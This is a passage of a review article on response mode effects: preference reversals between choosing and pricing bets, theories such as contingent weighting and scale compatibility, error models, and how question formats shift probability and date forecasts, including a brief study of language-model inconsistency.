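# Response mode effects in stated preferences and forecasts

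## Procedure invariance and the theories of why it fails

A response mode is the form in which a person answers a question, such as choosing between options, naming a price, giving a rating, or stating a probability or a date. Many of these forms should convey the same preference or belief, much as miles and kilometres convey the same distance. Since the early 1970s, psychologists and economists have shown that these forms often do not, and that the answers differ in a consistent direction.

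The standard demonstration uses two bets. The P-bet offers a likely win of a modest sum, here an 8/9 chance of $4. The $-bet offers an unlikely win of a large sum, here a 1/9 chance of $40. Losing either bet pays nothing. Their average payoffs are fairly close, at $3.56 for the P-bet and $4.44 for the $-bet. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reported that 71% of participants chose the P-bet, but 67% set a higher minimum selling price on the $-bet. At least 38% must therefore have done both. Choosing one option while putting a higher price on the other is called a preference reversal, a pattern that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in 1971.

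### What the principle requires

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, describe procedure invariance as the principle that equivalent procedures for assessing preferences should give the same preference order. They compare preference with physical measurement. One can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on the two sides of a pan balance, which resembles choice, or by weighing each separately, which resembles pricing. We expect both methods to give the same answer.

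For the bets, procedure invariance means that a person chooses A over B exactly when they price A above B. This follows from two simpler conditions. First, the price of a bet must be its true cash equivalent, so that the person prefers the bet to any smaller sum and any larger sum to the bet. Second, preferences must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference reversal therefore means that at least one of these conditions has failed, but it doesn't show which one.

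Description invariance is a separate requirement that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Ordinary framing effects violate it, as when people choose differently after hearing a treatment's survival rate than after hearing its mortality rate. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) described a value function with one curve for gains and another for losses, so a change of wording can move an outcome from one curve to the other. With the two bets, the wording can stay fixed, so that the person reads of the same 8/9 chance of $4 each time and only the form of the answer changes.

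Procedure invariance applies to beliefs too. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990), in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, define it as the requirement that equivalent procedures yield the same ordering of "options or events". Forecasts need a stricter requirement, because two ways of asking could yield the same order of events but dates for each event that differ by decades.

Let F(t) be the probability a person assigns to an event having happened by year t, so that F is their cumulative distribution for the event's date. In the fixed-years format, a question gives a year m and asks for F(m). In the fixed-probabilities format, a question gives a probability, say 50%, and asks for the year in which F reaches it. Both formats ask about the same F, so someone who gives 2050 as the 50% year should answer 50% when asked for the probability by 2050.

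The general rule is that F(m) is at least 50% exactly when F first reaches 50% in year m or earlier. This holds even if the curve has jumps or flat stretches. It also holds if a person doubts that the event will ever happen and their curve never reaches 50%, in which case the consistent answer in the fixed-probabilities format is "never".

The rule lets a survey test procedure invariance without asking anyone the same thing twice. The survey assigns people at random to one of the two formats. If procedure invariance holds, the share of one group giving at least a 50% chance by year m should match the share of the other group naming m or an earlier year, apart from sampling error. The medians should match for the same reason, though the averages need not. AI researchers surveyed this way gave much later dates when they answered in probabilities than when they answered in years.

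### Contingent weighting

Tversky's general explanation was that people often have no settled preference or belief and construct one while answering. This alone does not predict which way the answers will shift. In the more specific contingent weighting model of Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, people trade an option's attributes off against each other at a rate that depends on the response mode.

For a bet that pays a sum or nothing, the attributes are the probability of winning and the payoff. A simple version of the model gives each bet a score:

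score = a·ln(probability) + b·ln(payoff)

The weights a and b say how much each attribute counts. Logarithms appear because probability and payoff combine by multiplication, which logarithms turn into addition. The P-bet scores higher when

a·ln(8/9) + b·ln(4) > a·ln(1/9) + b·ln(40).

Collecting terms gives a·ln(8) > b·ln(10). The P-bet therefore wins only if a/b exceeds ln(10)/ln(8), or about 1.11. Suppose the ratio is 1.2 when a person chooses and 1.0 when the person sets prices. These weights are illustrative, not estimates from data. With b set to 1, the scores are:

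| Response mode | a/b | P-bet score | $-bet score | Bet favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.05 | P-bet |
| Pricing | 1.0 | 1.27 | 1.49 | $-bet |

A modest shift in the ratio causes a reversal if it crosses the threshold. The threshold depends on the pair of bets, so the model does not imply a reversal for every pair. If the large prize were $20 instead of $40, the threshold would drop to ln(5)/ln(8), about 0.77, and the same person would favour the P-bet in both response modes.

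The model also implies that preference reversals come mainly from people overpricing $-bets. A sure sum has a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so each bet's score converts directly into the sure sum that would match it. With the choice weights, the P-bet is worth $3.47 and the $-bet $2.86. With the pricing weights, they are worth $3.56 and $4.44. Moving from choice to pricing therefore adds 8 cents to the P-bet and $1.58 to the $-bet. Slovic and colleagues derive that the discrepancy, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to the logarithm of the probability of winning. It is about 20 times larger for a bet with a 0.1 chance of winning than for one with a 0.9 chance.

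A model whose weights can differ between response modes can fit many patterns after the fact. How well it explains them depends on whether there is an independent reason for the weights to shift in a particular direction, and its proponents offered two such reasons.

### Scale compatibility and prominence

Scale compatibility is the hypothesis that an attribute gets more weight when it is measured in the same units as the answer. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so payoffs should get more weight in pricing than in choice.

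Slovic and colleagues borrowed the idea from the study of how people operate equipment. A square array of four stove burners is easier to control with a square array of knobs than with a row of them. They suggest that a similar fit could affect judgment in two ways. Translating an attribute into the units of the answer takes extra mental work, which may reduce the attribute's influence, and the form of the answer may draw attention to whatever resembles it. Anchoring could add to the effect. A person pricing a bet might start from the payoff and adjust downward too little for the chance of losing.

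The hypothesis has a weak point, which its authors acknowledge. They have no independent way to measure how compatible an attribute is with a response. They reply that the idea is not circular so long as an experimenter can vary compatibility on purpose, and in many cases the ordering is plain enough. It yields some definite predictions about preference:

- Reversals between choice and pricing should become rarer when the prizes are not money.
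- They should still occur without any risk, for example between a small payment soon and a large one later, because the size of the payment and the price are both in dollars.
- In matching, where a person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally good, filling in a probability should favour the P-bet and filling in a payoff should favour the $-bet.

The hypothesis is harder to apply to forecasts of dates. It doesn't predict the direction of the effect until someone specifies which of a forecaster's considerations resemble years and which resemble probabilities.

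The other proposed source of shifting weights is the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute tends to count for more in choice than in matching, regardless of units. Suppose a shopper cares more about quality than price and adjusts the price of the better of two products until the two seem equally good. Procedure invariance implies that the shopper should then be indifferent between them, but the prominence effect implies that the shopper will tend to choose the higher-quality product.

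To apply prominence to bets, one has to know which attribute matters more. Slovic and colleagues take it to be probability. They had seen no reason beforehand to rank probability above money and came round to the idea only after their matching results did not fit scale compatibility alone, though they also point to earlier evidence that probability dominates people's ratings of bets. On that assumption the two effects bear on the response modes as follows:

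| Response mode | Scale compatibility favours | Prominence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Neither | P-bet |
| Matching by probability | P-bet | Neither |
| Matching by payoff, and pricing | $-bet | Neither |

If only scale compatibility operates, support for the P-bet in choice should lie between its levels in the two kinds of matching. If only prominence operates, support should be the same in both kinds of matching and higher in choice. If both operate, they push choice and pricing in opposite directions, which would help explain why the classic reversal is so large and hard to remove.

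The most important attribute gets more weight in choice than in matching. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) favour the explanation that the two tasks invite different kinds of thinking. Choice is a qualitative task and suits the qualitative strategy of taking the option that is better on the most important attribute. Matching is quantitative, since the person has to produce a number, and that leads people to work out how much of one attribute makes up for a loss of the other. This fit between task and strategy is strategy compatibility, whereas scale compatibility is a fit between units. Fischer and Hawkins extend the effect to qualitative and quantitative tasks in general, grouping judgments of preference strength with choice and cash valuations with matching.

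Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999) later proposed, in *Goal-based construction of preferences*, that the prominent attribute gets more weight when the goal of the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. The two accounts make the same predictions about ordinary choice and matching. Their predictions would differ only in a task that asked for numbers in order to tell options apart, or for choices in order to make them equal.

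### A change of rule instead of a change of weights

Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, divide a judgment into three steps. A person turns the stated probability and payoff into subjective values, combines them into an overall impression, and converts the impression into an answer. They propose that the response mode affects the second step, so that people keep the same subjective values but change the rule for combining them. On their analysis, contingent weighting places the effect in the first step.

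A probability p has a subjective weight s(p), and a payoff x has a utility u(x). According to the theory, people add the two when they rate how attractive a bet is, so the rating rises with k·s(p) + u(x), where the constant k puts both terms on a common scale. When they set a price, they multiply the two, so the price rises with s(p)·u(x).

The two bets from the start of the section show how this produces a reversal. For simplicity, suppose s(p) = p, u(x) = x and k = 50. Adding gives 48.4 for the P-bet and 45.6 for the $-bet. Multiplying gives 3.56 and 4.44, which reverses the order even though the subjective values are the same.

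The theory is testable because it assumes that s and u do not change between tasks, which its proponents call scale convergence. Without this assumption, the two theories would be hard to tell apart for simple bets, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Researchers can test whether one set of subjective values fits both ratings and prices. Bets that combine a possible win with a possible loss provide another test.

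The theory mainly addresses ratings and prices, however, whereas the classic reversal is between choices and prices. *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making* (Mellers, Chang and colleagues, 1992) extended it to judgments of how strongly a person prefers one bet to another. This version keeps the subjective values fixed but lets the weight of each attribute depend on how much the two bets differ on it. The weights therefore shift with the contrast between the bets, not with the units of the answer.

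The expression theory of Goldstein and Einhorn (1987) addresses the third step. As Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum describe it, a person judges how far a bet's worth lies between its worst and best outcomes, then marks the same proportion on the response scale. If the P-bet lies 80% of the way up and the $-bet 15%, they get ratings of 80 and 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, but prices of $3.20 (80% of $4) and $6 (15% of $40). The $-bet is rated lower but priced higher because its price scale is longer.

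### Explanations that blame something else

All of these theories hold that procedure invariance fails. Other explanations treat preferences as stable across response modes, or attribute the results to the failure of a different axiom of rational choice.

One possible explanation is intransitivity. A person might price every bet at its true cash equivalent and still have circular preferences. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested for this in *The causes of preference reversal* by adding a sure sum to the usual pair of bets. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices them at $3.25 and $5, and then chooses between each bet and a sure $3.50. If intransitivity explains the reversal, the person will take the $-bet over $3.50 and $3.50 over the P-bet, which completes the circle. Someone who takes $3.50 over the $-bet has overpriced the $-bet, and someone who takes the P-bet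 over $3.50 has underpriced the P-bet. Either of these last two choices is inconsistent with the price the person gave that bet.

The payment procedure may also explain why procedure invariance fails. Many experiments pay people by a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised. The participant states a minimum selling price for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the participant plays the bet. Someone who obeys expected utility theory does best by stating the bet's true cash equivalent.

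But the procedure is itself a lottery with a bet inside it, so people may lose the incentive to be truthful if they violate the independence axiom or the reduction axiom. Under the independence axiom, mixing two prospects with the same third prospect leaves the preference between them unchanged. Under the reduction axiom, only the final odds of a multi-stage lottery matter. People who violate either axiom could have stable preferences and still state misleading prices. If this explanation is right, reversals should fade when experimenters drop the random offer, for instance by using the prices only to decide which bet the participant plays. The explanation also gives no reason to expect reversals when people simply state what a delayed payment is worth to them.

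Random error is the explanation that assumes the least, since everyone makes mistakes. Suppose each person has a true favourite, chooses against it with probability e and prices against it with probability f, both below one half and the same for everybody. If a share q truly favours the P-bet, then reversals in the usual direction exceed those in the opposite direction by (2q − 1)(f − e). Error can therefore produce more reversals in the usual direction when most people favour the P-bet and pricing is noisier than choice. But it cannot produce opposite majorities in choice and pricing, as in the 71% and 67% that Tversky reported, because errors of this kind move a majority toward an even split without reversing it.

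An error theory can avoid that result if the errors differ between the bets. Few people would price a bet above its prize, so careless prices would rarely exceed $4 for the P-bet but could reach $40 for the $-bet. Defenders of the theory would have to measure the errors, perhaps by asking the same people the same questions twice, and show that errors of that size and distribution produce the observed reversals without any change in how people value the bets.

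## Experiments on choosing, pricing and matching

### Choice and price

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported three experiments with similar designs. Participants first chose between the two bets in each of several pairs, then priced every bet separately. The bets in a pair had nearly the same average payoff and, unlike the simplified bets described earlier, included possible losses. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $-bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were $3.95 and $3.94, respectively.

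In the first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets and, after about an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In the second, 66 students considered 49 pairs of imaginary bets and named the highest price they would pay for each bet. The third had only 14 participants, but they played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings and sold them by the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure. They gave every answer three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider.

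| Experiment | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | Choice and price agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 42.5% | 3.1% | 54.4% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 27.1% | 12.7% | 60.2% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 32.1% | 4.8% | 63.1% |

In the first experiment, participants who chose the P-bet later priced the $-bet higher 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 participants did so every time they chose the P-bet. Those who chose the $-bet later priced the P-bet higher only 6% of the time. Braga (2003) argues in *Preference Reversal* that the challenge to the theory of rational choice comes from this asymmetry, because careless answers would produce some reversals in both directions even if everyone's preferences were stable.

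Having participants buy rather than sell the bets weakened the effect, mainly by lowering the prices they gave for the $-bets. Sellers priced the $-bets $3.56 above their average payoff, while buyers priced them 4 cents below it. Prices for the P-bets fell much less, from 7 cents below the average payoff for sellers to 44 cents below for buyers.

The second experiment also had enough pairs of bets to show which features people responded to. Participants chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when the P-bet did. The size of the losses made no difference to prices. The ratio of the two prizes, by contrast, correlated 0.55 with the number of people who priced the $-bet higher and −0.03 with the number who chose the P-bet.

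After the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 participants and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. One student had chosen the P-bet in all three rounds. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of his interview, he priced the $-bet at 500, 650 and 550 points, and the P-bet at 400 each time. Going by his final answers, he should be willing to buy the $-bet for 550 points, swap it for the P-bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the cycle. Of the 11, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how such a cycle would lose them points, and two refused to change anything.

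Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973) reported the same effect among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. Reversals occurred both for bets that lose money on average and for bets that gain it.

Economists were still doubtful, and David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) ran experiments that, in words Braga quotes, were "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They suspected that people had no reason to think hard about imaginary bets. The real bets of 1971 did not convince them, because participants won points and learned only at the end what the points were worth. Playing every bet also raised participants' expected income as the session went on, which might have changed their attitude to risk.

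Grether and Plott therefore paid one group a flat $7 and let another group play for real money, with one task drawn at random at the end to determine the payment. People paid the flat fee priced the other bet higher in 56% of the cases where they chose the P-bet, compared with 70% for those playing for money. The words "selling price" might have prompted people to haggle out of habit, so in a further experiment participants instead named the amount that would leave them indifferent between the bet and the money. Their preferences reversed about as often.

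Later attempts reduced the effect, but reversals remained frequent and lopsided in all of them. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) multiplied the nominal stakes by 100, though in play money that participants later exchanged for a share of a real fund. On the four pairs of bets also used by Grether and Plott, participants reversed 45% of their P-bet choices, compared with 67% in the earlier study. Reilly (1982) put participants' $4 stake on the desk in front of them at the start, which seems to have reduced reversals a little, and found that telling them each bet's average payoff also made reversals less frequent. Stakes and attention evidently affect how often people reverse.

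### Choice and matching

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a similar disagreement in problems that involve no gambling. In one problem, about 600 people die each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and the transport ministry is considering two safety programmes.

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When respondents were asked to choose, 67% picked programme X. Other respondents saw the same table with the cost of X left blank and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million, for example, would find X at $40 million as good as Y, and therefore X at $55 million worse than Y. Only 4% of the matching answers implied a preference for X.

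Programme X prevents 70 more deaths than Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 for each additional death prevented. Two thirds of the people who chose between the programmes were willing to have the ministry pay that, but almost none of those who filled in a cost were. The second group could have reached their answers by keeping the cost per death prevented constant. Programme Y prevents 30 deaths at $400,000 each, and at that rate preventing 100 deaths, as X does, would justify spending $40 million.

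The direction of the gap between choice and matching fits the prominence effect, assuming people care more about lives than budgets. A hiring problem produced a smaller gap in the same direction. About two thirds of respondents chose an engineer with better technical knowledge over one who was better with people, but only about a third favoured the technical candidate in matching.

### Intransitivity or mispricing

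None of these results shows whether people price the bets wrongly or have circular preferences. Tversky and colleagues separated the two with the sure-sum test described earlier, which they applied to the reversals in which the sum happened to lie between the two prices. With the earlier figures, a P-bet priced at $3.25, a $-bet priced at $5 and a sure sum of $3.50, the four possible patterns of answers had these shares:

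| $-bet or $3.50? | P-bet or $3.50? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $3.50 | Intransitivity | 10.0% |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| $3.50 | P-bet | Both bets mispriced | 18.4% |

The second and fourth rows together show that people had overpriced the $-bet in 84% of the reversals.

Reversals also persisted when the researchers dropped the random offer and used prices only to decide which bet a participant would play. They concluded that failures of the independence and reduction axioms could not adequately explain the effect.

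They then looked for the same effect in options without risk. Participants considered delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When choosing between two payments, they took the earlier, smaller one 74% of the time. But when they named the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they priced the later, larger one higher 75% of the time. More than half of the responses were reversals in this direction, and fewer than 10% were reversals in the opposite direction. Overpricing of the larger payment was again the main cause of the reversals, as scale compatibility predicts.

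### How much error can explain

The case for mispricing relies on counts of inconsistent answers, but people can also answer inconsistently by accident. Suppose that everyone prefers the P-bet, but only 90% choose it and only 60% price it higher, because pricing is the harder task. If the errors are independent, 36% of people (0.9 × 0.4) will choose the P-bet and price the $-bet higher, and 6% (0.1 × 0.6) will do the opposite. These errors would produce roughly the asymmetry found in the classic experiments, even though nobody's preferences changed.

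Lichtenstein and Slovic had tested much the same error model as the one described earlier. Let p be the share of answers from people who truly prefer the P-bet, and let r and s be the error rates in choosing and pricing. Let a and d be the shares of consistent answers, for the P-bet and the $-bet respectively, and let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The model then implies

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)].

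The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The value of p that comes closest to fitting is one half, and at that value the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. One kind was far more common than the other, so Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the model.

The argument doesn't cover the case where people choose by tossing a coin, because the denominator, which equals (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s), is then zero and the formula puts no limit on p. Suppose everyone in the first experiment truly preferred the $-bet, chose at random, and priced the P-bet higher 11.6% of the time, as participants actually did. The two kinds of reversal would make up 44.2% and 5.8% of answers, fairly close to the observed 42.5% and 3.1%. Other evidence suggests that the choices were not random. Participants rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average on a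 scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings were just as high when they reversed as when they were consistent.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, give the most general version of the error explanation. In their model, each person has one stable value for a bet, and their answers scatter around it. The scatter may be wider in one task than in the other. If it is symmetric, a person who prefers the safer option will choose it at least half the time and value it more highly at least half the time. Stable preferences therefore require each person's two probabilities to fall on the same side of one half. Earlier researchers had tested whether the two probabilities were equal, which stable preferences do not require.

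What this allows in a whole population depends on the other assumptions. If errors can differ between people with different preferences, opposite majorities are possible. For example, half of a group might prefer the P-bet and always choose it, but price the two bets as if by coin toss. The other half might prefer the $-bet and always price it higher, but choose as if by coin toss. Then 75% of the group will choose the P-bet and 75% will price the $-bet higher. The share favouring the P-bet differs by 50 percentage points between the two tasks, which is the largest difference these assumptions allow. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average and are unrelated to the errors, opposite majorities are impossible.

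O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these limits to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 newer ones from two studies by McGranaghan and colleagues (2024 and 2026). The usual pattern, in which the safer option does better in choices than in valuations, appeared in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones. But even on the strictest of these assumptions, only 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the newer ones fell outside the limits for stable preferences. After allowing for sampling error, the figures were 20% and 12%.

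These low figures are weak evidence that preferences are stable, because a test that permits so many outcomes will miss many real differences. The newer data allow a sharper test. The same people made choices and gave valuations, and the experiments form 84 groupings, each with one lottery and one valuation task but four or six different values of the alternative. When the alternative is a sure sum, for example, researchers can estimate the sum at which people would split evenly between the cash and the lottery, and compare it with the average valuation. Symmetric error makes people switch more gradually from the lottery to the cash as the sum rises, but it does not move this midpoint, so it cannot explain a difference between the midpoint and the average valuation.

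With this method, and assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groupings. The direction was not consistent, however. Choices showed more aversion to risk in about half of the groupings and valuations showed more in the other half. The difference depended partly on the options:

- Between a sure sum and a lottery with two outcomes, choices tended to be more cautious.
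- Between a sure sum and a lottery with three outcomes, valuations tended to be more cautious.
- Between two lotteries with two outcomes each, neither tended to be.

In the 1990 decomposition, the share of reversals due to overpricing is therefore probably less exact than it looks. The sorting began with people who had priced the $-bet above the sure sum, and a chance error can put someone in that group. A person who values the bet at $3 but carelessly writes $5 counts as having overpriced it, even if they would not do so again. The finding about intransitivity is safer. If circular preferences had caused most reversals, errors would have had to disguise nearly all of them to leave only 10% of reversals classed as intransitive.

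Error also does not easily explain some of the other results. In the traffic-safety problem, choice and matching differed by 63 points, which exceeds the 50-point limit even under the weakest assumptions. The gap for delayed payments was about 49 points, which is consistent with stable preferences only if the participants closely resembled the odd population of coin-tossers described above. In the second experiment of 1971, choices varied with the losses while prices varied with the prizes. If both had been noisy measures of a single preference, they should have varied with the same features of the bets.

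The newer data therefore support the claim that procedure invariance fails, but not that pricing always makes people look more willing to take risks. McGranaghan and colleagues designed their lotteries to study other questions, so the reanalysis does not directly retest P-bets against $-bets. The comparison closest to the 1990 one, between a sure sum and a two-outcome lottery, went in the classic direction, but it accounted for only 14 of the 84 groupings.

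### Language models

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for a similar inconsistency in six language models. They gave each model a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both are on sale for the same price, the required change should be $100. The two kinds of answer disagreed persistently in all three domains. Ford and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and compared the average answers, so random variation does not explain the disagreement.

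## Experiments on probability forecasts

Experiments on preferences can show that two answers conflict but rarely which one is wrong, because there is no independent measure of what a bet is worth to someone. Predictions, however, can be scored against what happens. They also let researchers test scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute counts for more when it shares the units of the answer, without the prominence effect influencing the results.

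### Predictions in dollars, grades and ranks

Slovic and colleagues told 77 Stanford students the 1986 market value of each of twelve large American companies, in billions of dollars, and its 1987 rank by profit among the country's top 100 companies. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its 1987 rank by market value. The most accurate student would win $75. Both groups had the same information and were predicting the same outcome, so they should have put the companies in the same order.

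In the dollar predictions, the 1986 dollar figure had 64% of the weight and the profit rank had the rest. In the rank predictions, the dollar figure's share fell to 32%. This shift changed the predicted order of some companies. Chevron had the higher market value in 1986 ($18.0 billion against $15.5 billion), but Dow Chemical had the better profit rank (16th against 26th). On average, the dollar group put Chevron ahead and the rank group put Dow ahead.

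These weights come from regressions on average answers, so the researchers also looked at individual students' predictions for the 21 pairs in which one company had the higher market value and the other the better profit rank. Students predicting dollars favoured the company with the higher market value 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students predicting ranks.

Comparison with the actual outcomes shows that the response mode affected the direction of the students' errors as well as the order of the companies. The dollar group's average prediction was too high for all twelve companies, while the rank group placed eight of the twelve below their actual rank. The dollar predictions alone could have suggested that students overrate large companies, and the rankings alone that they underrate them.

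A second study found a smaller effect. In it, 258 University of Oregon students predicted how ten hypothetical students would do in a history course, given each one's letter grade in one other course and class rank in another. The letter grade carried 51% of the weight when participants predicted a grade and 40% when they predicted a rank. When one student had the better grade and another had the better rank, participants favoured the one with the better grade 58% of the time when predicting grades and 42% when predicting ranks.

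Anchoring on the grade or rank shown could produce this pattern. To remove the anchor, Slovic and colleagues had another 78 students pick which of two people would do better in history. Half picked who would get the higher grade and half who would get the higher rank, which is practically the same question. The first group picked the student with the better letter grade 56% of the time and the second group 49%. The gap shrank from 16 points to 7, so anchoring probably explains part of the effect on numerical predictions, though the two tasks differ in other ways.

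### Two ways to draw out a distribution

The two question formats described earlier for dates work for any uncertain quantity. Respondents supply values for given probabilities in the fixed-probabilities format, and probabilities for given values in the fixed-values format, which is the general version of the fixed-years format.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared two formats for eliciting probability judgments in a 1974 paper in *Science*, using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, members of one group gave either a low value that they thought had a 10% chance of being above the true value, or a high value that they thought had a 10% chance of being below it. A second group received the first group's median answers and stated the odds that the true value lay above each low median or below each high one. If the formats had agreed, the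 second group would have answered 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1.

Because the true distances and other quantities were on record, Tversky and Kahneman could also count how often the truth fell beyond the stated values:

| Format | Probability given to the truth lying beyond the value | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | 24% |
| Fixed values | 34% on average | 26% |

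The group that produced values was overconfident by 14 points, and the group that produced probabilities was too cautious by 8. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to people's starting points. Someone who has to produce a value starts with a best estimate and does not move far enough from it, so the distribution is too narrow. Someone who has to produce a probability may start with even odds or with the value in the question, and either starting point makes the odds less extreme. The experiment could not show which of these two starting points people used.

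All the values in this comparison came from the edges of the distribution. A pull toward even odds has a large effect there but none at the median, where the probability is already 50%. It widens the distribution without moving its centre, so it would not by itself explain why AI researchers' median dates are later when they answer in probabilities.

### Producing an interval and judging one

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) and others found that people are fairly realistic when they judge a given statement, such as that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, but very overconfident when they have to produce an interval. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) note in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that intervals people call 100% certain often contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

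Hansson and colleagues explain the gap without anchoring. They suggest that someone estimating Burma's population recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative of Asia. This has little effect on judgments about a given interval, because the share of a random sample that falls inside the interval is, on average, the right answer. It distorts the intervals people produce themselves much more, because a small sample usually spans less than the full range and may also be too high or too low.

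Suppose the person recalls three countries and gives the range from smallest to largest as a 100% interval. If Burma and the three others are effectively random draws from the same set, Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size, so it falls inside the range only half the time. With n recalled countries the chance is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is only 75% for seven. A second person, asked how likely the same interval is to contain the true value, recalls a fresh sample, finds about half of it inside the interval, and correctly answers 50%. When Hansson and colleagues simulated this process with the populations of 188 countries, 100% intervals based on three countries contained the true value about half the time.

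They then tested the idea on 40 students. Twenty produced intervals for countries' populations at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. The other twenty judged the probability that each of those intervals contained the true population. Both groups worked with the same intervals, whereas earlier experiments had compared two-sided intervals with questions about only one side of the distribution. The judges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points and the producers by significantly more. When the judges then produced their own intervals, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

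The theory does not fully fit the results, because it predicts almost no overconfidence among the judges. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have recalled some of the same countries. If a judge recalls exactly the countries that someone else used to build an interval, that interval will look certain to the judge too. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two further experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged intervals instead of producing them.

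In both this work and the 1974 comparison, people gave narrower distributions when they produced values than when they judged them. Judging was still biased, but in opposite directions, as the people who judged values in 1974 were too cautious and those who judged intervals in 2003 were somewhat too confident.

### Listed values as hints

In a fixed-values question, the researchers choose the values, and respondents may treat that choice as information. If a survey lists inflation rates from −12% to 12%, respondents may assume that the researchers know the subject and have put the plausible rates near the middle.

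Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, varied the list of inflation ranges shown to respondents in a survey of about 1,300 Americans in December 2021, when inflation was about 7%. Each respondent divided 100 percentage points of probability among the ranges to forecast inflation over the next twelve months. Some respondents saw the standard list from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had ten ranges centred on zero. Others saw that list moved up or down, stretched or compressed, or with some ranges split or merged.

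| List of ranges | Average forecast | Average probability of falling prices |
|---|---|---|
| Moved down 12 points | −0.32% | 36% |
| Standard | 5.56% | 9% |
| Moved up 12 points | 8.15% | 3% |

The average forecasts exaggerate the effect. On the lowest list, every positive rate fell into a single open-ended range, which the researchers treated as 0% to 8%. A respondent who was sure of 7% inflation would therefore have counted as about 4% in the average. The probabilities of falling prices don't depend on this assumption, and they still differ by a factor of more than ten.

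Doubling the width of the ranges roughly doubled respondents' apparent uncertainty, from a standard deviation of 3.08 points to 6.08. They used about six of the ten ranges, whatever their width. Splitting the ranges near zero raised the total probability that people gave to inflation between −2% and 2% from 13% to 20%. Germany's central bank repeated two of the variations with more than 4,000 households in June 2022. Moving the list up by four points cut the probability that households gave to falling prices by 48%, compared with 37% in the American survey. Splitting the ranges near zero had almost the same effect in both surveys.

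These results don't show whether respondents treat the list as a hint. Right after the probability question, the Americans also gave a single best estimate of inflation, and shifting the list of ranges had no significant effect on it. If respondents had used the list to judge what inflation to expect, their best estimates should have shifted as well. With about 100 people per version, the survey could have missed a small change, but a simpler explanation is that many people fill in such a list by position, putting most of the probability near the middle and spreading it over about six ranges.

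Either habit distorts answers less if the list suits the respondent. In two later experiments, Becker, Dürsch and colleagues (2025, *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*) centred the list on each household's own best estimate, and households gave fewer inconsistent answers. A fixed-probabilities question avoids the problem because it lists no values.

### Which format works better

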